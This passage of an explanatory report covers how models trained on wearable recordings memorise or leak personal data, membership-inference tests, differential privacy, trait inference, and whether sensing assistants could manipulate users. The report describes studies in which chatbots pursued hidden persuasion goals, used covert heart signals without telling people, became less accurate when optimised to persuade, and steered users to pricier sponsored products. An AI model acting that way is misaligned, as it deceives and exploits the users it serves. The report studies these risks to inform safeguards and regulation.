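How much a model memorises about a person also depends on the amount of other data. *Hubble* (2025) trained language models on collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with sensitive passages inserted. Models memorised a passage better when it made up a larger share of the collection, and could forget passages that appeared only early in training. One wearer's address would therefore be safer among the recordings of millions of people. The risk would be much higher if a company fine-tuned a personal copy of a model on a year of one wearer's recordings.

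Image generators also memorise training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made 500 attempts to recover each of the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, and got about 100 near-copies in total. Noor and colleagues also cite studies that found memorisation in speech-recognition software.

The personal information a model can leak depends on the kind of output it produces. A robot model that outputs only hand positions cannot output a phone number, but a world model that generates video could in principle reproduce the inside of someone's kitchen.

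### Testing whether someone was in the training data

Models of physiological signals don't output words or pictures, so researchers look for memorisation with membership tests. These check whether particular data was in the training set, usually by looking for suspiciously accurate predictions.

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict the next stretch of a recording. One set of models was trained on the brain waves of 20 hospital patients, using one minute of recording from each, cut into nearly 15,000 overlapping pieces. An attack designed to detect training data identified only 7 per cent of the individual training pieces while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 outside pieces. When the attack combined each patient's pieces, it identified all 20 patients with no false positives. A long record is riskier than a single reading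 because many weak signs about one person add up.

That attacker could train practice models on recordings from the same people. Without that advantage, the best attack detected 42 per cent of the patients. On household electricity use, it detected 13 per cent of the households without the advantage and 73 per cent with it. Household routines resemble each other more than brain waves do. Wrist data averaged by the minute probably falls between the two.

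In the electricity experiments, the attacks also weakened as the number of people grew, although the largest group had only 80 people, compared with SensorFM's five million. SensorFM's developers describe moving a one-day window along each record in steps of 8 to 24 minutes, which could repeat each minute in about 90 training examples. Their total of 175 million examples, or 35 per person, implies that they kept far fewer windows than this method could produce.

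The closest test to SensorFM's method comes from Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, because their models also fill gaps in a record. Some records are easy for any model to complete, so a small error alone proves little. The researchers therefore calculate

$$R(x) = \frac{L_T(x)}{L_R(x)}$$

where $L_T(x)$ is the tested model's error on record $x$ and $L_R(x)$ is the error of a similar model that never trained on it. A low ratio suggests memorisation. The team then hid part of each electricity record and used the model's reconstruction to judge whether the hidden part contained a peak. Those judgements were right 78 per cent of the time in general and 90 per cent of the time for records that the membership test had flagged. Much of the success therefore needs no memorisation, because people's electricity use is fairly predictable.

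Someone who runs a membership test normally already has the person's recording and learns only that it was in the training data. That matters little if it shows only that the person owned a Fitbit, but being in the brain-wave dataset would reveal that they had been a hospital patient.

### A guarantee for the whole person

Differential privacy, which the Vermont researchers used to make synthetic ring data, can also protect the people whose data trains a model. To protect a whole person, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

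$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

for every possible dataset $D$, where $D'$ is the same data with all of one person's records added or removed, and for every set $S$ of models that training could produce. In words, no outcome becomes much more likely because that person took part. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, which developers usually set well below one divided by the number of people, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

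The inequality limits every membership test, including those not yet invented. Ignoring δ, a test that wrongly identifies one non-participant in 1,000 as a participant can correctly identify at most 0.27 per cent of participants when ε is 1, and 15 per cent when ε is 5. The same limit applies to anything a developer later computes from the model without going back to the data.

To obtain the guarantee, the developer works out how each person's data would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total. Noor and colleagues tested the shrinking alone and found it unreliable. With Gemma-3-1B, it raised the share of secrets reproduced after 50 repetitions from 62 to 83 per cent. When they added noise as well, at an ε of 5, none of the four models reproduced any secret in 9,600 attempts. The protection also lowered accuracy on a test of whether one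 sentence follows from another, from 87 to 74 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and from 79 to 47 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B. Guessing scores 33 per cent on this test.

The standard method protects one training example at a time, so the ε of a person who supplies $k$ examples is up to $k$ times as large, which means much weaker protection. For a phone number that appeared 50 times, Noor's ε of 5 becomes 250, which guarantees nothing in practice. The models' failure to reproduce any secret is therefore evidence only about the attacks the team tried. An ε of 1 for each day of watch data would become 35 for a typical SensorFM participant. To protect wearers properly, a developer has to limit each person's total influence on the model.

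Google's VaultGemma shows another limit. Google pretrained it with differential privacy applied to each sequence of text rather than to each person. After ordinary fine-tuning on new data, it still reproduced 46 per cent of the secrets that appeared 50 times.

Differential privacy does not protect facts about a person that appear in other people's recordings. If a woman and her colleagues all record her talking about an illness, protecting her recordings does not remove the information from theirs. Differential privacy also does not hide patterns across the population, which developers want a model to learn. If poor sleep and a fast pulse at night often go with depression, the model can apply that pattern to someone whose data was not used in training.

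### Estimating facts about anyone

SensorFM's inputs do not include anyone's age, but a simple formula fitted to the largest version's embeddings predicts age with an average error of 3.9 years, compared with 7 years for the smallest version. The largest version's predictions of body-mass index have a correlation of 0.81 with the true figures, compared with 0.45 for the smallest.

Narayanswamy and colleagues also measured how much the predictions improved when they added each person's stated age, sex, race and body-mass index.

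| Prediction | Gain for the smallest model | Gain for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year heart disease risk score (correlation) | 0.283 | 0.042 |
| Pre-diabetes (AUC) | 0.069 | 0.003 |
| Depression (AUC) | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| In work (AUC) | 0.014 | 0.000 |

The gain shrank as model size increased on nearly every task. This may be partly because a better model has less room to improve, but the age predictions suggest that the large model had already learned some of these traits from the signals. Deleting the age column from a set of watch records would therefore do little to hide people's ages.

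SensorFM was not pretrained on the people in these tests, so the results show that a model can estimate things about people outside its pretraining data, such as who was on Medicaid, the American health insurance for people on low incomes (AUC 0.81). Erturk and colleagues at Apple give current pregnancy as an example of what a watch model should detect. They suggest that changes in walking and activity could help, though a pregnant woman might not want the company that makes her watch to find out this way.

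Other sensors also reveal personal traits.

- **Movement:** In a second 2023 study, Nair and colleagues surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players and could infer more than 40 of their personal attributes, including some about health, from head and hand motion alone.
- **Gaze:** In 2018 Sabrina Hoppe and colleagues tracked the eyes of 42 people running an errand on a university campus. Software sorted them into low, medium and high scores on four personality traits with 40 to 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.
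- **Words:** In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Reddit comments of 520 people. It inferred attributes such as location, income and sex correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Transcripts of everyday speech would offer similar clues.

Claims about voice need more caution. Researchers in Britain collected coughs and speech from more than 67,000 people who had taken Covid tests. Software appeared to detect infection well from the recordings, with an AUC of 0.85, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers compared people with similar symptoms and backgrounds. The software had mostly picked up signs that someone felt ill.

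First-person video needs less subtle inference, because a model that can read a label can read the one on a medicine bottle.

Estimates that are accurate on average can still be wrong about many individuals. In one SensorFM test, about 11 per cent of the people took medication for depression or anxiety. The formula's F1 score, which combines the share of those people it found with the share of its positive answers that were right, was 0.40. This means it missed at least about 60 per cent of the people who took medication, or at least about 60 per cent of those it flagged did not take any, or both. An employer or insurer who acted on such estimates would often harm people the estimates were wrong about.

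### Records that an assistant reads

An assistant does not need to memorise or estimate facts it can look up in a user's stored records. Yuan and colleagues list lifelong personalised memory among the main research goals for smart glasses. Stored records are usually the most exact of the three kinds of knowledge and the easiest to delete.

Narayanswamy and colleagues' health assistant combined stored records with estimates, and doctors preferred its summaries when it had SensorFM's predictions. Of the 31 people it wrote about, 12 were generally healthy and 19 had a chronic condition such as diabetes or depression. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three summaries for each person, always starting from the same basic facts and daily watch figures.

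| Version | What Gemini received in addition |
|---|---|
| A | SensorFM's predictions, for example of high blood lipids, depression and disturbed sleep |
| B | The person's actual results, which covered only metabolic health |
| C | Nothing |

Four doctors rated all 93 summaries on five criteria: context, personalisation, justifiability, relevance and harm. This gave 1,860 ratings. The doctors did not know that some summaries contained a model's predictions. They rated both A and B higher than C on all five criteria, and the difference between A and B was not statistically significant.

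A test on 31 people can easily miss a difference, and version A covered more topics than version B, so the researchers' conclusion that SensorFM's predictions were as useful to the assistant as real results is too strong. The doctors also agreed only moderately about relevance and not at all about justifiability. They saw each person's blood results but no measure of depression, so they could not check the depression prediction. Extra detail made the summaries look better to doctors, but the experiment does not show that the detail was right.

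A summary of someone's watch data that mentions possible depression can stay in the conversation history after the person deletes the data, so an estimate can become a lasting record.

### One day, three routes

Suppose Marta, a teacher, wears a watch and glasses that record all day. She sleeps for four hours. At the pharmacy she reads out her phone number, as she does every month, and collects an antidepressant. In the evening she tells her sister that she may leave her job.

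Her phone number appears 12 times in a year of transcripts. If a company trains a language model on them, that might be enough for someone to extract the number from a small model fine-tuned on her recordings, but probably not from a large one trained on millions of people's. The talk with her sister happened once, so it is much less likely to be extracted. A health model can use patterns it learned from other people to estimate from her pulse and sleep that she may take an antidepressant. Her assistant also has the evening's transcript, and anyone who gets into her account can read it.

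| Safeguard | Extracting her phone number from the model | Estimating that she takes an antidepressant | Reading the talk with her sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses to let the company train on her data | Stops it, unless other people recorded the number | No effect | No effect |
| The company trains with differential privacy for each whole person | Makes it very unlikely, with the same exception | No effect | No effect |
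| She deletes her stored records | No effect on a model already trained | Stops estimates from old data, but not from new readings | Stops it, if the company deletes every copy |
| The company keeps transcripts only on her device | Stops it, if training also stays there | No effect if the watch data still leaves | Protects against a break-in at the company, but not against someone with her device |
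| A law or contract forbids health estimates | No effect | Stops it, if the company obeys | No effect |

Even if Marta refuses to let a company train on her data, it can still estimate facts about her, because the model can learn the patterns from people who agreed. To prevent that, she would have to keep the watch's readings away from whoever runs the model, or rely on rules about what they may do with them. Her sister has even fewer options, because her side of the conversation is in an account she cannot open.

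## Could such data make AI better at manipulating people?

An assistant that can look up how a user slept, or estimate their mood from their pulse, could use that information when trying to change their mind. Researchers have tested most parts of this process separately but rarely together.

### Help, persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion openly offers facts and reasons and lets people weigh them. Manipulation is a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. A helpful prompt only reminds people of something they have already decided to do.

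Suppose Marta has set her watch to remind her to walk more. A buzz after two hours at her desk is a helpful prompt. If her assistant suggests a firmer mattress, shows her reviews and prices, and tells her that the maker pays for the recommendation, it is persuading her. If it waits until a day when she has slept only four hours and then falsely tells her that the offer ends in an hour, it is manipulating her.

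Lying to her about the offer would be manipulative on any day. A wearable also helps the system choose when to approach her, and even an accurate advertisement becomes manipulative if the system holds it back until she is too tired to think it over.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind count an attempt at manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because it disregards the person's right to decide. Any further harm depends on whether it works and whether it leaves the person worse off.

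### Five steps

The worry is that a wearable assistant could manipulate people automatically and improve with practice. That would take five steps.

| Step | In Marta's case | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The device senses her state | Her watch records short sleep and a fast pulse | Shown, since watches already do this |
| A model infers mood or vulnerability | It estimates that she is stressed | Shown, but only a little better than guessing in daily life |
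| The system picks a message and a moment | It advertises the mattress late that evening | Shown that messages and prompts work, but personal data has added little |
| It observes her reaction | It records whether she buys | Shown, since apps already track steps and sales |
| It adjusts | It drops the messages that failed | Shown in exercise apps and single conversations, only inferred for persuasion over months |

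No published study appears to have tested all five steps together in ordinary life.

### Reading a mood outside the laboratory

The EmoPhone data, from Korean students' phones and Fitbits, gives a good idea of how well software can infer moods in daily life. Over three yearly rounds, the students also answered 53,139 short questionnaires about how they felt at that moment. Zhang and colleagues' models used only data from before each questionnaire to predict whether the answer would be high or low. The table gives the AUC of the best model in each case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

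| Answer | Same people, later in the study | New people, same year | Another year's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Arousal (how alert or agitated) | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.564 |
| Valence (how pleasant the mood) | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.541 |
| Task disturbance | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.537 |

The models did best with people whose data they had been trained on, but even then they did not do well. Their AUC for stress was 0.627, which means a model labels about 59% of moments correctly if its scores for stressed and unstressed moments form two bell curves of equal width. Anger was the easiest feeling to predict, with an AUC of 0.673, and feeling depressed was one of the hardest, at 0.548. The models also used phone data, so a watch alone would probably do worse.

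Long-lasting conditions are easier to detect than passing moods. SensorFM's score of 0.73 for depression, for example, drew on many days of data from each person. A persuader may not need to infer mood, because a watch measures sleep fairly directly, and poor sleep alone may make a person vulnerable enough to manipulate.

### Choosing the moment

The best-known evidence on timing comes from HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. In its first trial, 44 adults wore wrist trackers for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly either sent a suggestion suited to the person's circumstances or sent nothing. Researchers call this a micro-randomised trial because it randomises each person many times (here up to 210) instead of assigning them once to a group. The design let them compare the half-hour after a suggestion with similar half-hours when the app sent nothing.

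According to *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019), the app sent a suggestion 60 per cent of the time when the person was available, and never while they were walking or driving.

| Suggestion | Extra steps in the next 30 minutes, at the start | Extra steps, averaged over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 167 (66%) | 35 (14%) |
| To go for a walk | 271 (107%) | 59 (24%) |

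Chance could plausibly explain the average of 35 steps, and 59 steps is less than a minute's walk. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the effect of the walking suggestions was no longer detectable by day 29. Daily text messages to 93 students added 729 steps a day at first, but that effect also wore off.

The researchers found no sign that sending suggestions only at home or at work would be more effective than sending them whenever people were available. This is weak evidence against smarter timing, because location is a crude guide to whether someone is receptive.

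Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested exercise prompts timed by signals from the body. They recorded each person for a day to learn how the variation between heartbeats usually changed with movement. Over the next three days, a wearable heart monitor prompted a one-minute exercise whenever that variation had been unusually low for 13 of the last 28 minutes. It also sent prompts at random times. Sixty people did slow breathing in one trial, and 50 focused on their breath or on an object in the other.

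Stress and brooding fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, whether a sensor triggered the prompt or it came at random. Heart-rate variability rose more after the sensor-triggered prompts, so the timing affected people's bodies but not how much better they felt.

People can also like prompts that suit their schedules without acting on them more often. In *Role of Tailored Timing and Frequency Prompts*, 39 of 40 health workers liked the tailored reminders they received from a stress programme, but they used the programme no more than colleagues on the standard version. In all these trials people had to make an effort, but accepting an offer can take one tap, so good timing might matter more in selling.

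### Choosing the message

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with those facts than against a person without them. The facts did not measurably help human debaters.

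The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. They still estimate a 49 per cent improvement in the odds, but the plausible range runs from slightly lower odds to more than double. The study was too small to settle whether the personal information helped.

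A much larger experiment suggests that it helps a little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about a political issue, and measured their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people about eight points. The table shows how much various changes added.

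| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 points |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 points |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Using a different version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 points |

The personal information included the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions demographic and political details. No method of personalisation added more than one point. None used signals from the body, which might reveal something that a questionnaire does not.

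*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also reports mixed results. Personalised appeals written by AI raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A wearable system that misreads stress 41% of the time would therefore often send the wrong message.

Using manipulative tactics more often does not reliably make an AI more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment. In the policy conversations, it used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when the researchers told it to, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions often changed minds equally well. Appeals to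 fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. The researchers did not test highly personalised manipulation.

### Learning from the reaction

HeartSteps later replaced its fixed probability with an algorithm that learns. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) explains that the algorithm uses the time of day, recent activity, the weather and earlier reactions to estimate whether a suggestion will help. The higher the estimate, the more likely it is to send one. *Did we personalize?* (2023) examines a trial of 91 users with mildly raised blood pressure, in which the algorithm's reward was the logarithm of the steps each person took in the next half-hour. If the reward were sales, the same algorithm would learn when Marta is most likely to buy.

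The 2026 paper also describes a simulator of app users. The researchers pretrained it on data from about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers for All of Us, a large American health study, then refined it with data from HeartSteps trials to plan the next trial. Such a simulator is the clearest way training on wearable data could help a persuader, because a system could practice on simulated people before trying anything on real ones.

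Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether learning from people's reactions in conversation makes chatbots more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points for open models and about 0.63 for commercial ones, more than personalisation did in either case. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a system optimised to change people's minds can start to mislead them without being told to.

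Daily use also affects how people see an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of the person's background, and others had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Closeness would have far more opportunity to develop with an assistant that someone wears all day than with one they open for 20 minutes.

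### The nearest thing to a full test

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the whole chain. In the study, 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset with a heart sensor and eye cameras each held four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against an opinion they held, on topics such as education or the cost of living. In two of the conversations, it received measures of the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn, with instructions to infer their state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned of the sensing only halfway through.

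| Result | With sensing | Without sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before participants knew (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations, before and after they knew, in which opinion moved towards the chatbot | 25 of 47 | 12 of 46 |

The signals may not have caused these large differences. The version without sensing also lacked the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. Those instructions alone could have made the chatbot more forceful, and it did ask fewer questions with sensing on. In an earlier check, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the readings and the instruction to use them, but in only 15 per cent when it had the instruction alone. The readings therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, but nobody knows whether it inferred people's states correctly. A fairer comparison would keep the instructions and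 give the chatbot a stranger's heartbeat data.

The experiment covers sensing, inference, choice of message and adjustment within a few minutes. It does not cover choosing when to deliver a message or learning over weeks. A headset in a quiet room also gives cleaner signals than a watch on a bus. GPT-4 Turbo had no special training on bodily signals for the study, so the result concerns using wearable data in a conversation, not training on it.

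### Small effects and large numbers

A sceptic can explain why the gains from sensing should be small. Let $r(a,s)$ be the chance that message $a$ works on someone in state $s$. The most that knowing the state can add is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a r(a,s)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[r(a,s)\big]$$

which is the success rate when the system matches the message to the state, minus the success rate of the best single message for everyone. If the same message works best in every state, $G$ is zero.

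Suppose one message works on 12 per cent of stressed people and 8 per cent of calm ones, a second does the reverse, and people are stressed half the time. Without sensing, either message works 10 per cent of the time. With perfect sensing the rate is 12 per cent. With a model that is right 59 times in 100, it is

$$0.59 \times 12 + 0.41 \times 8 = 10.36 \text{ per cent}$$

so most of the gain disappears. The sceptic can add that people get used to prompts, as HeartSteps found, and that a watch company caught exploiting its customers' bad nights would lose sales and face lawsuits.

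However, a company can repeat a small effect many times. If ten million wearers each received one such offer a day, an extra 0.36 percentage points would mean 36,000 more sales a day, or 13 million a year. A persuader can also wait for the moments that the model rates most stressful. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 69% of the top tenth of moments by that rating would really be stressful. And a system that learns can change its message when the old one loses its effect.

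This reply is stronger for purchases than for beliefs, because every sale counts even if the next offer fails, while small shifts in opinion add up only if they last. In Hackenburg's study, about 40 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Nobody has shown that the effect keeps growing with repeated conversations.

### Who would gain

Advertising gives companies a reason to use such data to manipulate people. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google put advertisements in its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant, spoken or typed, to choose the posts and advertisements they see, but said it would not use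 conversations about sensitive subjects such as health or politics to target advertisements. That restriction would not stop a system from inferring stress from the way someone asks about another subject, such as the weather.

None of these announcements mentions using readings from the body, but chatbots can already sell without them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a fifth of the products on offer were sponsored. When a chatbot only listed those products first, shoppers chose one 26.8 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than with an ordinary search page. The rate was much higher when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and more than half of shoppers still chose a sponsored product after a warning that the chatbot would promote some items. A seller might therefore decide that sensors are not worth the trouble.

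Most of 23 leading models will recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price if their operator gently encourages it, according to earlier research that *Just Ask for a Table* builds on. The paper's remedy is for the user to ask for a table. That is harder with glasses that have no display, because the wearer hears one recommendation at a time.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

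Both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Buying one overpriced mattress would hardly qualify, but the Google DeepMind team points out that small harms to individuals may still add up to a large harm to society. The Act's preamble does state that harm can build up over time, which gives regulators some room to act against repeated small manipulations. The list of vulnerabilities also leaves out being tired, lonely or recently bereaved, the temporary states that a wearable is best able to detect.

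A separate ban covers systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not normally use staff watches to monitor who is angry. The ban has several gaps:

- It does not protect customers or people at home, where most wearables are in use.
- It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as pulse or tone of voice, so software that judges mood from a transcript probably falls outside it.
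- The Act does not treat tiredness or pain as an emotion, so a system that looks for exhausted people is not doing emotion recognition.

Elsewhere, the Act generally requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but that may not be enough. After Wei's participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of getting used to the chatbot. One participant who knew about the sensing still could not tell what the chatbot was doing with it.

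Wei and colleagues recommend that users be able to turn sensing off without losing the service, and that companies log which signals reached the model and when. Regulators would need such logs to enforce a ban on manipulation by timing. Marta's mattress advertisement might be entirely accurate, and regulators could learn only from the log that the system had waited until she slept badly to send it.
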